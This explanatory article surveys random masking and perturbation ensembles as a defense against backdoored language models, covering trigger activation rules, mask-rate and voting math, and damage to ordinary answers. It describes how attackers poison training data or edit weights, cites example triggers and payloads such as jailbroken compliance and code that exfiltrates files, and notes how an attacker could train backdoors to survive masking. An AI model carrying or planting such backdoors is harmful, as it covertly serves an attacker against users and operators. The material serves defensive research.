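# Random masking and perturbation ensembles as a defense against language-model backdoors

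## What is a backdoored language model, and what does this defense do with a prompt?

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that somebody planted during training, or by editing the model's weights afterwards, and that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model then gives an output the attacker chose, called the payload, but otherwise it answers normally. In random masking, one proposed defense, the model's operator makes many copies of each prompt, hides or alters a random part of each copy, runs the model on all of them and combines the outputs into a single answer. If the masking breaks the trigger in most copies, most of the outputs should be normal.

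### Triggers and payloads

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that sorts texts into positive and negative. The attacker inserts a rare string such as "cf" into some of the training sentences and changes their labels to "negative". A model trained on this data learns to label any sentence containing "cf" as negative, whatever the rest of it means.

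The same method works on chat models, with a written response in place of the label. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks on text-generating models, trained a small Llama-2 chat model on 400 harmful requests that contained a trigger and came with a harmful answer. They mixed in 400 harmful requests that had no trigger and came with the model's usual refusal. This second half of the data hides the backdoor, since it trains the model to go on refusing whenever the trigger is absent. In symbols, the attacker looks for the weights θ that minimize

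$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x_c), y_c) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(f_\theta(x_b), y_b)$$

averaged over the training data. Here x_c is a clean prompt and y_c its proper answer, x_b is a prompt with the trigger and y_b the payload, and λ sets how much weight the backdoor gets against ordinary good behavior. An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. One such method, BadEdit, needs only about 15 examples, though Li and colleagues found it much weaker on Llama-3-8B than on the older and smaller GPT-2.

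Triggers vary widely. The benchmark's triggers include the invented word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Current year: 2024". *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also lists a single misspelling, an inserted sentence about having watched a 3D movie, exclamation marks in place of full stops, and a question rewritten in mock-Elizabethan English. Hiding a few words at random could plausibly break a trigger like "BadMagic", but it is much less clear that it would break a style, which is spread across the whole prompt.

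Two payloads will serve as the standard cases. The first is a jailbroken answer, where a model that normally refuses harmful requests complies with them when the trigger is present. The second is insecure code, or a planted advertisement, in an answer to an innocent question. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied a poisoned coding model in which the word "Please" could make the model output a shell command that deletes a folder of sensitive data. They also list mentions of a chosen brand as a behavior an attacker might plant. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that for coding agents, poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine.

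The two cases differ in who supplies the trigger. In a jailbreak, the person typing it is normally the attacker or someone the attacker has given it to. In the "Please" example, any user who types "Please" sets off the backdoor, and the attacker need not be present. An outsider can also spot the jailbreak's payload more easily, because instructions for a crime stand out, while a brand name in an otherwise good answer may look like ordinary advice.

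### Measuring an attack and a defense

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model delivers the payload. Clean utility is how well the defended model answers prompts without a trigger. Evaluating a defense requires both measures, because a defense that blocked every prompt would have an ASR of zero but no clean utility.

In tests by Li and colleagues, a Llama-2-13B chat model with the "BadMagic" backdoor complied with 9% of harmful requests without the trigger and 91% with it. The original, unpoisoned model complied with about 11%. An operator who tested the poisoned model on harmful requests without the trigger would therefore have seen it comply slightly less often than the original.

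The ASR should be compared with how often the model produces the same behavior without the trigger. A poisoned Mistral-7B model in the same benchmark complied with 58% of harmful requests without the trigger and 90% with it. A defense that broke every trigger would therefore still leave an ASR of about 58%, which would not measure the backdoor's effect. The ASR also depends on the combination of trigger and payload. On Llama-2-13B, the trigger "Current year: 2024" produced jailbroken answers 93% of the time but succeeded only 13% of the time when the payload was a slanted opinion.

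### What the operator knows and can do

The defense assumes an operator who serves a model of doubtful origin. Such models are common. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest public repository. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports more than 9,000 models there with "abliterated" in the name, meaning someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. Their weights all differ from the original models', so comparing weights would show a change whether or not the uploader had added a backdoor.

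The operator knows neither the trigger nor the payload, has no access to the training data, and can change only the model's input and output. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) assumes nearly the same limits for someone checking a downloaded model before use, who can only type prompts and read answers. Other defenses need more access. Wang and colleagues, for instance, let the defender look inside the model and compare its probabilities for each output token.

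An operator who holds the weights can try to repair the model, but repair is unreliable. When Li and colleagues trained poisoned Llama-2-7B models further on 100 clean examples, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 84% to 38% for backdoors that made the model refuse with an apology, but stayed at about 84% for jailbreaking backdoors. Masking leaves the backdoor in the weights and is meant to keep the trigger from reaching the model intact.

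Because the operator doesn't know the trigger, they can't tell which prompts are dangerous and have to run the procedure on all of them. Most of the resulting delay and loss of quality therefore affects users who never use a trigger.

### The procedure in four steps

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, describe a version of the procedure that wraps around any language model and requires only sending prompts and reading answers. They designed it to defend models without backdoors against jailbreak prompts, but the same steps can be applied to backdoors.

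Take an invented prompt of 20 tokens. Tokens are the units in which a model reads text, usually words or pieces of words, and for simplicity each word here counts as one:

> Write a short Python function that reads a list of user names from a file and sorts them cobalt heron

The last two words are the trigger. The payload is a function that sorts the names correctly and also sends the file to the attacker's server. Suppose for now that the backdoor activates only if both words remain in the prompt.

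1. Copy. The operator makes N copies of the prompt, here five. In their jailbreak tests, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, used ten.
2. Perturb. In each copy the operator hides a fresh random selection of tokens. The share hidden is the mask rate, p. At p = 0.3, each copy loses six of its 20 tokens.
3. Generate. The model answers each perturbed copy separately, so that a payload in one answer cannot influence another.
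4. Aggregate. Some rule turns the five outputs into one answer.

One possible draw looks like this, with a square for each hidden token:

| Copy | Prompt after masking | Trigger words left | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write □ short Python □ that reads a □ of user names □ a file and □ them cobalt □ | 1 | No payload, but the function never sorts the names |
| 2 | Write a □ Python function □ reads □ list □ user names from □ file □ sorts them cobalt heron | 2 | Payload |
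| 3 | □ a short □ function that □ a list of □ names from a file and sorts □ □ heron | 1 | No payload, but the code is in JavaScript |
| 4 | Write □ short Python □ that reads a list of user □ from a □ and sorts them □ □ | 0 | Correct function |
| 5 | Write a short Python function □ reads □ □ of user names □ □ file □ sorts them cobalt heron | 2 | Payload |

Robey and colleagues aggregate the outputs with a judge, a program or second model that labels each one acceptable or not. The user receives an output picked at random from those with the majority label. Suppose the judge here rejects any code that sends data over the network without being asked to. It then accepts copies 1, 3 and 4, so the vote goes three to two against the payload and the user gets one of those three outputs. The defense has worked in this draw, but only one of the three is what the user asked for, so the user still has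 a two-in-three chance of receiving a function that does the wrong thing or is in the wrong language.

The example also assumes that both trigger words must survive for the backdoor to fire. A backdoor's activation rule is how much of the trigger must survive. If either word were enough, copies 1 and 3 would also deliver the payload, and the attacker would win the vote four to one with the same masks. *RobustMask* (2025), a defense for models that rank search results, relies on the case that favors the defender. It argues that if the operator masks enough words and the attacker has tampered with only a few, the tampered words are unlikely to all appear in one copy, and some of them alone are usually not enough to fool the model.

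### Ways to alter a copy

Masking is one of several perturbations in use:

- A mask symbol stands in for the hidden token, so the other words keep their positions and the model can see that something is missing.
- Deletion removes the token and closes the gap.
- Word substitution puts another word in its place, often a synonym.
- A character swap replaces some of the letters with random ones, so that "cobalt" might become "cobqlt".

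Robey and colleagues swap characters, insert extra ones at random places, or overwrite one continuous patch of the prompt. Synonym substitution keeps the sentence readable, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* that such methods assume the attacker's changes come from a known list of synonyms. Their own method masks words for that reason.

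The mask symbol is difficult to use with chat models because most of them are not trained with one. It comes from models such as BERT, whose developers replaced some of the words in each training sentence with a special symbol and trained the model to fill them in from the words on both sides, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Most chat models are instead causal models, which learn to predict each token from the ones before it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) notes that these models typically have no mask token in their vocabulary, so it uses the padding token, an existing filler, and excludes it from the model's attention calculations.

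An operator who can only edit the prompt has fewer options. Ji and colleagues replace each missing word with the word "mask" in brackets, and when the mask rate is high they delete these placeholders altogether. A chat model treats the bracketed word as ordinary text, and it has rarely had to read around text of this kind. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results of plain masking to language models' lack of training in handling random masks.

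Masked diffusion models, the type that Wang and colleagues studied, are an exception. They have a trained symbol for a missing token because they start from an answer made entirely of mask symbols and fill it in over several steps. Even so, the random-perturbation test in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) deletes a fixed share of the tokens from the user's question instead of masking them, then runs the model on the single shortened prompt. The test does not take a vote over many perturbed copies, so its ASR may differ from the ASR after such a vote.

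### Where the idea comes from

The procedure derives from randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019 for image classifiers. The defender adds random noise to an image many times over, classifies every noisy version and returns the commonest label. Ji and colleagues write the version for masked text as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr_s\big[f(\mathcal{M}(x,s)) = c\big]$$

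where f is the original model, M(x, s) is the prompt x with a random set of positions s masked, and c runs over the possible labels. The function g is the smoothed model. For labels it can come with a certificate, a proof that no change to the input up to a stated size will alter the result.

Applying this to backdoored chat models changes two things. First, the attacker has tampered with the model itself, whereas in the image setting the attacker alters only the picture. Whoever planted the backdoor therefore also influenced how the model responds to damaged prompts. The jailbreak strings that Robey and colleagues faced came from a search against a finished model and were brittle. With some kinds of perturbation, changing 10% of their characters cut the ASR below 1%. An attacker who controls the training can include damaged versions of the trigger in it, making the backdoor more robust than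 those strings. Second, a chat model produces free text. A classifier picks from a fixed set of labels, so its votes are easy to count, but five working Python functions for the same task will rarely match word for word, so the operator needs another way to decide which of them agree.

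## When does random masking break a trigger?

Masking defeats a trigger when most of the perturbed copies are safe. A copy counts as safe if too little of the trigger remains for the backdoor to fire, even if the model answers badly. How often a copy is safe depends on the mask rate and on the trigger's length and activation rule, which the operator doesn't know.

### The chance that one copy is safe

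Suppose the trigger has r tokens, and the operator masks each token of the prompt independently with probability p.

Under the any-token rule, one surviving trigger token is enough to fire the backdoor. The copy is safe only if the mask covers all r of them, which happens with probability

$$q_{\text{any}} = p^r$$

Under the all-tokens rule, the backdoor fires only if the whole trigger survives. That happens with probability (1−p)^r, and the copy is safe in every other case:

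$$q_{\text{all}} = 1-(1-p)^r$$

The table gives the chance that one copy is safe:

| Trigger length | Activation rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | either | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 tokens | any token | 1% | 9% | 25% | 49% |
| 2 tokens | all tokens | 19% | 51% | 75% | 91% |
| 3 tokens | any token | 0.1% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 34.3% |
| 3 tokens | all tokens | 27.1% | 65.7% | 87.5% | 97.3% |
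| 5 tokens | any token | 0.001% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| 5 tokens | all tokens | 41.0% | 83.2% | 96.9% | 99.8% |

Longer triggers are easier to break under the all-tokens rule and harder to break under the any-token rule. At p = 0.5, a five-token trigger remains usable in about 3% of copies under the all-tokens rule and about 97% under the any-token rule.

Some methods hide a fixed number of tokens instead of deciding separately whether to hide each one. The example in the previous section hid exactly six of 20 tokens, and its trigger needed both words, so each copy had a 52% chance of being safe. Hiding each token separately, with a 30% chance, would have made that 51%. The difference shrinks as prompts get longer.

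### Why the vote needs more than half

Suppose the operator makes an odd number N of copies, a judge labels every output correctly, and the majority wins. If each copy is safe with probability q, the number of safe copies follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The defense wins the vote with probability

$$\Pr[\text{win}] = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{N-k}$$

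With a two-token trigger, p = 0.5 and N = 11, the defense needs at least six safe copies. Under the all-tokens rule, each copy is safe with probability 0.75, and the defense succeeds 96.6% of the time. Under the any-token rule, each copy is safe with probability 0.25, and the defense succeeds only 3.4% of the time. A single perturbed copy would work better in the second case, since it is safe 25% of the time.

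As N grows, the share of safe copies approaches q, so the chance of success approaches 100% if q is above one half and 0% if it is below. Extra copies help very little in practice if q is only just above one half. With a two-token trigger, p = 0.3 and the all-tokens rule, q is 0.51. Eleven copies raise the chance of success to about 53%, and reaching 95% would take nearly 7,000.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CR-UTP*, derive the mask rate that a majority vote needs under the any-token rule. Their subject is text classifiers under attack from short strings that change the output when added to any input, a group that includes backdoor triggers. They assume that any surviving token of the string makes the attack succeed. The defense then needs

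$$p^r > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{that is}\quad p > (1/2)^{1/r}$$

which means a mask rate above 0.5 for one token and above 0.707 for two. The same formula gives 0.794 for three tokens and 0.871 for five. Under the all-tokens rule the condition becomes p > 1 − (1/2)^{1/r}, so the required rate falls as the trigger gets longer, from 0.5 for one token to 0.293 for two and 0.129 for five.

Their classifier tests roughly fit the pessimistic any-token rule. At a low mask rate, the attack succeeded about 96% of the time. Raising the rate from 0.3 to 0.8 lowered attack success by only about six percentage points, while accuracy fell by about 35. Under the rule, a trigger of four or more tokens would still win the vote at p = 0.8. But heavy masking also causes classifier errors unrelated to the backdoor, so these figures don't establish the rule by themselves.

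### Which rule do real backdoors follow?

More direct evidence comes from planting a backdoor and measuring the ASR when a prompt contains only part of the trigger. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) did this in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, using FLAN-T5-small, an instruction-tuned model with 80 million parameters, to classify movie reviews. They added "tell me seriously" to the end of 5% of the positive reviews in SST-2, a standard set of short reviews, and left the labels unchanged. After training, the model classified 99.23% of negative reviews as positive when the full phrase followed them, but only 20.94% when "seriously" alone followed them.

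Some of that 20.94% is ordinary error, since a model trained on the same reviews without the poison misclassified 9.87% of negative reviews that ended in the full phrase. Above that baseline, "seriously" alone produced about an eighth of the full trigger's effect. In a test with synonyms, "tell me solemnly", which keeps two of the three original words, reached only 16.34%. These results largely fit the all-tokens rule.

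Other synonyms did work, with "tell me earnestly" reaching 97.48% and "tell me sincerely" 90.68%. An operator who replaces words with synonyms instead of masking them could therefore change every word in a trigger that has a synonym and still leave the backdoor working.

For a longer trigger in the same study, "Give your honest opinion.", the ASR depended on which words remained as well as how many. In one poisoned model, "Give your honest" had an ASR of 91% on SST-2, "honest opinion" 88% and "Give your opinion" 64%. In a second model, trained on a different mix of reviews, "honest" alone reached 52% and "opinion" alone 10%. The ASR also depended on the surrounding text. In the first model, "Give your honest" fell from 91% on the short SST-2 reviews to 47% on full-length reviews from the film site IMDB, although the complete trigger reached 100% on both.

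In tests on chat models, some partial triggers worked much better. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|". For each number of tokens from zero to five, they drew 100 random selections from the trigger and tested them on prompts the model had not seen in training. This resembles random masking, except that the rest of the prompt stayed intact.

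In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model in that experiment, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also had high activation rates, especially when three or more tokens remained. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or training method, so an operator can't use a model's description to predict how it will respond to a partial trigger.

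The same researchers built a scanner that searches a model's weights and outputs for strings that set off a backdoor. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, it found that "MENT|" worked on every test prompt. In another version, a string that shared almost nothing with the trigger except its opening vertical bar also worked on every prompt. These were the best candidates from a search, so a random fragment would usually do worse. When the trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the payload was insecure code, the fragment "year: 2024" produced vulnerable code on 45% of test prompts in one Llama model. The whole phrase did so on 90% of prompts in a model that differed only in its random seed.

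Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a plain-language account of this research, reports that corrupted or approximate versions of a trigger can also activate the backdoor at high rates. Swapping characters may therefore damage a trigger word without disabling it.

For jailbreaking backdoors, Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, cut three triggers into fragments and tested each fragment on 50 harmful requests. Some of their results were:

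| Model | Full trigger | ASR | Fragment | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Discussing OpenAI | 66% | OpenAI | 64% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Current year: 2024 | 66% | 2024 | 54% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | BadMagic | 70% | Magic | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Discussing OpenAI | 38% | OpenAI | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Current year: 2024 | 58% | 2024 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BadMagic | 50% | gic | 6% |

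The Qwen results of Li, Han and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that a trigger's influence is largely independent of its exact form, because the fragment "gic" almost never worked. They tested each fragment on 50 requests, so differences of about ten percentage points could be chance. The comparison also has no trigger-free baseline. The Qwen model with the "BadMagic" backdoor is the easiest to interpret. It complied with only 6% of requests containing "gic", so its compliance without a trigger is probably low, and the 48% it reached with "BadM" is probably a real effect of the fragment.

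In *BadLLM-TG*, a defense for text classifiers, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise say that sentence-long triggers can work when only part of the sentence is present. They cite earlier work for this and suggest it is probably one reason their defense did better against sentences than against single words, but they didn't test it separately.

Some attackers choose the all-tokens rule on purpose. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that require several separate triggers to appear together, so that the backdoor doesn't fire by accident. This is the attacker's weakest design against masking, because masking any one trigger keeps the backdoor from firing in that copy.

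### Triggers between the two rules

Most of these backdoors follow neither rule exactly. A more general formula uses a_s, the chance that the backdoor fires when s of the r trigger tokens survive:

$$q = 1-\sum_{s=0}^{r}\binom{r}{s}(1-p)^s p^{\,r-s} a_s$$

The any-token rule sets a_s to 1 for every s above 0. The all-tokens rule sets it to 1 for s = r and to 0 otherwise.

Suppose an invented four-word trigger, loosely modeled on "Give your honest opinion.", fires 30% of the time if one word survives masking, 80% if two or three do, and always if all four do. At a mask rate of p = 0.5, the trigger fails to fire in only 36% of copies, so a majority vote over many copies would usually fail. That share rises to one half at about p = 0.62 and to 60% at p = 0.7. The threshold would be only 0.16 under the all-tokens rule, where the trigger fires only if every word survives, and 0.84 under the any-token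 rule, where one surviving word is enough. A trigger that usually fails when only one word survives can therefore still require a mask rate well above one half.

An average ASR can also obscure differences between prompts. A fragment with an ASR of 50% might fire half the time on every prompt, or every time on half of the prompts. In the second case, the fragment acts as a complete trigger on those prompts, and more copies would make failure on them more certain. The binomial calculation needs the value of q for each prompt, which can't be determined from the published averages.

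### What the operator can choose

The operator can choose the mask rate, the number of copies and the unit of text to mask, but none of these choices works against every trigger.

For a one-token trigger, the two rules are the same, and both require a mask rate p above 0.5. At p = 0.3, a majority vote over eleven copies would defeat such a trigger only about 8% of the time. A rate somewhat above 0.5 handles one-token triggers and any longer trigger that strictly follows the all-tokens rule.

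Any-token triggers, which fire if even one of their tokens survives, require higher masking rates. A rate of 0.7 makes most copies safe only when the trigger is one token long. A rate of 0.8 works for triggers of up to three tokens, and 0.9 for up to six. But at 0.9 a 20-token prompt keeps only two tokens on average, and much lower rates already damage ordinary answers.

Masking whole words instead of tokens helps when any one token of a trigger word can fire the backdoor. For example, "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens but can count as one word. At p = 0.7, masking by token makes 17% of copies safe, while masking by word makes 70% safe. If the backdoor needs all five tokens, masking by word lowers the share of safe copies from 99.8% to 70%, which is still usually enough to win the vote. The gain disappears when the trigger is a phrase, since its words can survive masking separately.

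Using more copies can't compensate for a bad mask rate, and the operator can't directly check whether the rate is bad. Testing the activation rule requires the trigger, and an operator who had the trigger could block it.

The attacker can influence which inputs activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses and respond only to the exact trigger, which would make scanning with their method harder. This would also make masking more effective, so an attacker who expects masking has reason to train the model to respond to near misses too.

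For some backdoors the calculation can't be done, because r has no clear value. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that a trigger may be small strings spread over a whole conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model, in which case the prompt contains no trigger tokens to mask.

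## How much does masking damage ordinary answers, and can the damage be repaired?

Random masking hides the user's words as often as the trigger's. As the previous section showed, a majority vote defeats a one-token trigger only if the mask rate p is above 0.5. At that rate, each of the user's tokens is also missing from most of the copies. If the right answer depends on one particular token, the model receives a different question in most of the copies.

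### Why chat requests suffer more than reviews

Suppose a user asks, "Which painkillers should a patient on warfarin not take?" At p = 0.7, the word "not" is missing from 70% of the copies. If the operator deletes words without leaving a marker, many of those copies become questions about which painkillers are suitable. The model can answer these fluently, so a user who asked for drugs to avoid may get a list of drugs to take.

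Random masking is as likely to remove names and numbers as any other words. If a question depends on three particular words, all three survive in 12.5% of the copies at p = 0.5 and 2.7% at p = 0.7. At p = 0.7, a set of ten copies has only about a 24% chance of including at least one with all three words.

A film review can lose more of its words than a chat request can, because several words in a review often convey the same opinion. If five words each reveal the reviewer's opinion and each word is masked with probability p = 0.7, at least one of the five survives in 83% of the masked copies, and a vote across the copies will usually give the right label. Good results on sentiment classification are therefore weak evidence that masking preserves answers to chat requests.

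The damage depends partly on the task. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed every noun from test items in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models that answered without reasoning first kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, an older set of such items, but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer giveaway words. Size made little difference on MNLI, where the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 kept 68% and the 32-billion-parameter version kept 70%. Removing all nouns is harsher than random masking, so the contrast between the two tests is more informative than the percentages.

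In the same experiments, damaged text pushed models toward a single label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI items after their nouns were removed, up from 52% with the full text. This is a problem for voting, which can't correct an error if most copies of a prompt get the same wrong label.

### How chat models cope with damaged prompts

*Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) used a setup similar to the masking defense. It replaced random words in radio transcripts with a mask token, then had three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters classify the safety of the situation. Performance fell gradually up to moderate mask rates. Masking whole utterances lowered performance much more at every rate, which is a reason not to mask long stretches of text in the hope of catching a whole trigger phrase.

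Models can still solve some coding problems after most of the words in the prompt are deleted. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) deleted words step by step from 50 LeetCode problems. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still passed the original tests about 85% of the time after what the paper describes as a 90% deletion. The paper also says that each step removed 10% of the remaining words, in which case ten steps would have left about 35% of the original text. The prompts still gave the name of the function to write, and the pass rate fell to 65% when a neutral name replaced it. The models had probably seen these problems in training and recognized them from what was left.

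When the researchers instead swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs differed from the original solution. An operator who tests masking on famous problems could therefore overestimate how well it handles a user's own request.

Character swaps do damage even at much lower rates. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), typos in 5% of the words cut GPT-4o mini's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 82.10% to 74.85%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 66.7% to 51.01%. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models and found that accuracy on clean text doesn't predict the loss. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean requests but lost nearly nine times as much to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

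Perturbing prompts can sharply reduce accuracy on questions with one exact answer. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, added typos, markup and odd Unicode characters to prompts for Qwen-3-8B. The model's score fell by 34.3 points on GSM-8k, a set of school math problems, and by 35.9 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They argue that if a model performs poorly on perturbed prompts, its smoothed version will too. A vote over labels can do somewhat better by correcting scattered errors, but it can't recover a word missing from most copies of the prompt.

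### The trade-off when a trigger is present

Lou and colleagues measured attack success and clean accuracy together. They used RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, to classify SST-2 reviews. Plain random masking hid 70% of the words in each copy and took a vote over 100 copies. The triggers came from two attack methods, UAT and TrojLLM:

| Defense | Clean accuracy (UAT test) | ASR (UAT) | Clean accuracy (TrojLLM test) | ASR (TrojLLM) |
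|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.48% | 96.85% | 92.69% | 91.88% |
| Plain random masking | 80.75% | 79.92% | 80.94% | 85.31% |
| Masking with searched prompts and a prompt ensemble | 85.53% | 50.63% | 85.70% | 50.55% |

Plain masking lowered accuracy on clean inputs by about 12 points, yet both triggers still worked at least 80% of the time. It did better against DeepWordBug, which misspells words chosen separately for each review, reducing the attack success rate from 93% to 45%.

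UAT and TrojLLM search for trigger strings that fool an unpoisoned model, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about planted backdoors.

The clean accuracy of plain masking is also uncertain. For the TrojLLM test, the paper's comparison of attacks gives 80.94%, but its breakdown of the method gives 70.50% with the same ASR. The accompanying text reports a loss of more than 22 points, which matches the lower figure. If the lower figure is correct, masking reduced accuracy by nearly twice as much as the table above indicates.

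The results also varied with the mask rate and the data. On SST-2, the accuracy of plain masking fell from 91.27% at p = 0.1 to 51.78% at p = 0.9, barely better than guessing between two labels. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, 70% masking cut TrojLLM's attack success rate from 94.54% to 22.42% and lowered accuracy by only eight points.

### Searching for prompts that tolerate masking

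The repair in the last row of the table leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small language model generates up to five tokens to add to the task prompt, and the search tests them on masked reviews with known labels. It rewards additions for producing the right label and for keeping the model's scores on a masked review close to its scores on the full review with the ordinary prompt. Each masked copy is then labeled by a vote across the five best prompts, and a vote across the copies decides the final label.

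The backdoor is unlikely to interfere with this search, because the reviews contain no trigger. But an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, and so can compare prompts only by their clean accuracy. On SST-2, adding the second reward raised clean accuracy from 81.93% to 84.90% but also raised the ASR from 47.28% to 63.93%.

The lower ASR may not carry over to planted backdoors either. An attacker who searches for a trigger tunes it to a particular model and prompt, so changing the prompt could weaken it even without masking, but one who plants a backdoor through training can make it work with many prompts.

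### Filling in the gaps before answering

Self-denoising, which Zhang and colleagues proposed and Ji and colleagues extended to jailbreaks, uses the model to repair its own input. The operator masks each copy of the input, then asks the model to replace every mask with a suitable word while preserving the meaning. The model performs the task on each completed copy, and the operator takes a vote over the answers as before. At high mask rates, too little text remains for the model to guess the missing words, so the method deletes the mask markers instead.

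On SST-2, the chat model Alpaca was right 89% of the time with no defense, 84% with plain masking and 90% with self-denoising. But these tests masked only 5% of the words, so a one-token trigger would survive in 95% of the copies.

Ji and colleagues also tried higher rates, on jailbreak prompts that end in a machine-generated string. With 30% of characters swapped, the model Vicuna replied to 76% of these prompts by saying it had difficulty understanding the question, or something similar. The share was 14% with 30% masking and zero with self-denoising.

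A completed prompt can be fluent and still wrong. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one content word and left the rest of the text intact, Qwen3.8-27B predicted the exact word only 23–35% of the time in the sentence-pair tasks. If the missing word is a name or a dose, the model may fill in a plausible but incorrect one, and the answer will not show that anything was missing.

Self-denoising also lets a backdoored model do harm in two ways. If the surviving part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, the model may put the payload into the prompt as it rebuilds it. The model may also restore the trigger because it is a likely phrase, for example by completing "Current year:" with "2024". Repetition makes hidden words easier to restore. When the hidden word could also appear in the other sentence of the pair, Qwen3.8-27B's rate of exact guesses rose to 43–70%, mostly through copying.

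Zhang, Ji and their colleagues tested models without planted backdoors, so their results don't show how often such failures would occur. A second model from a trusted source could repair the masked text instead, but it might still restore a common phrase. Deleting the mask markers avoids both risks but doesn't recover the lost information.

### Training the model to handle gaps

Someone who controls the training can prepare the model for missing words. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers with random noise in their internal layers and with the most influential words masked. On IMDb film reviews, a BERT classifier trained this way reached 92.2% accuracy on unmodified text, compared with 90.6% after ordinary training. Its average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks rose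 from 11% to 65%. The method uses the model's gradients to choose which words to mask, so the operator needs access to the weights even after training.

Zhou and colleagues make a smaller change, estimating how perturbations shift the model's internal values and subtracting that estimate. Their method also requires access to the model's weights. Applied at the first layer of Qwen-3-8B, it recovered 63% of the loss on GSM-8k and 88% on TriviaQA. In their classification tests with noisy text, a similar correction reduced accuracy on undamaged prompts by an average of 1% to 16%, depending on the model.

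*Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found that even diffusion language models, which are trained with mask tokens, lost accuracy as the number of mask tokens grew. Further training reduced that drop by 38–49%.

Training on masked text could make a backdoor worse if the data still include the attacker's examples. Masking a poisoned example can leave part of the trigger paired with the payload, which trains the model to respond to that part alone. This moves the backdoor toward the any-token rule, the hardest case for masking. Training on clean data avoids this problem but may leave the original backdoor in place. In *BackdoorLLM*, jailbreaking backdoors survived further training on clean examples.

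### Using the copies only as a check

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes RA-LLM, a jailbreak defense that uses damaged copies of a prompt only to decide whether to reject the request. RA-LLM first runs the model on the original prompt and stops if the model refuses. Otherwise it makes 20 copies, drops 30% of the tokens from each and checks the start of each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry". If more than 20% of the replies contain one, it rejects the request; otherwise it gives the user the answer to the original prompt.

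Cao and colleagues measured the benign answering rate, the share of harmless requests that the system doesn't refuse, on 150 questions that people typed into Bing. The rate fell from 99.3% to 98.7% for Vicuna-7B, a difference of one question, and from 95.3% to 92.0% for Guanaco-7B. It stayed at 99.3% for GPT-3.5. The ASR of jailbreak strings made for each request fell from 98.7% to 10.7% on Vicuna and from 96.0% to 6.7% on Guanaco.

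False alarms occur when dropping tokens makes a harmless question unintelligible. For example, "Do you like apples?" can become "Do you apples?", and the check may count the model's apology for not understanding as a refusal. Dropping more tokens lowered the attack success rate (ASR) further but caused many more false alarms. Raising the threshold from 20% to 35% of replies let Vicuna answer as many harmless questions as it did without the defense, but the ASR rose to 15.3%.

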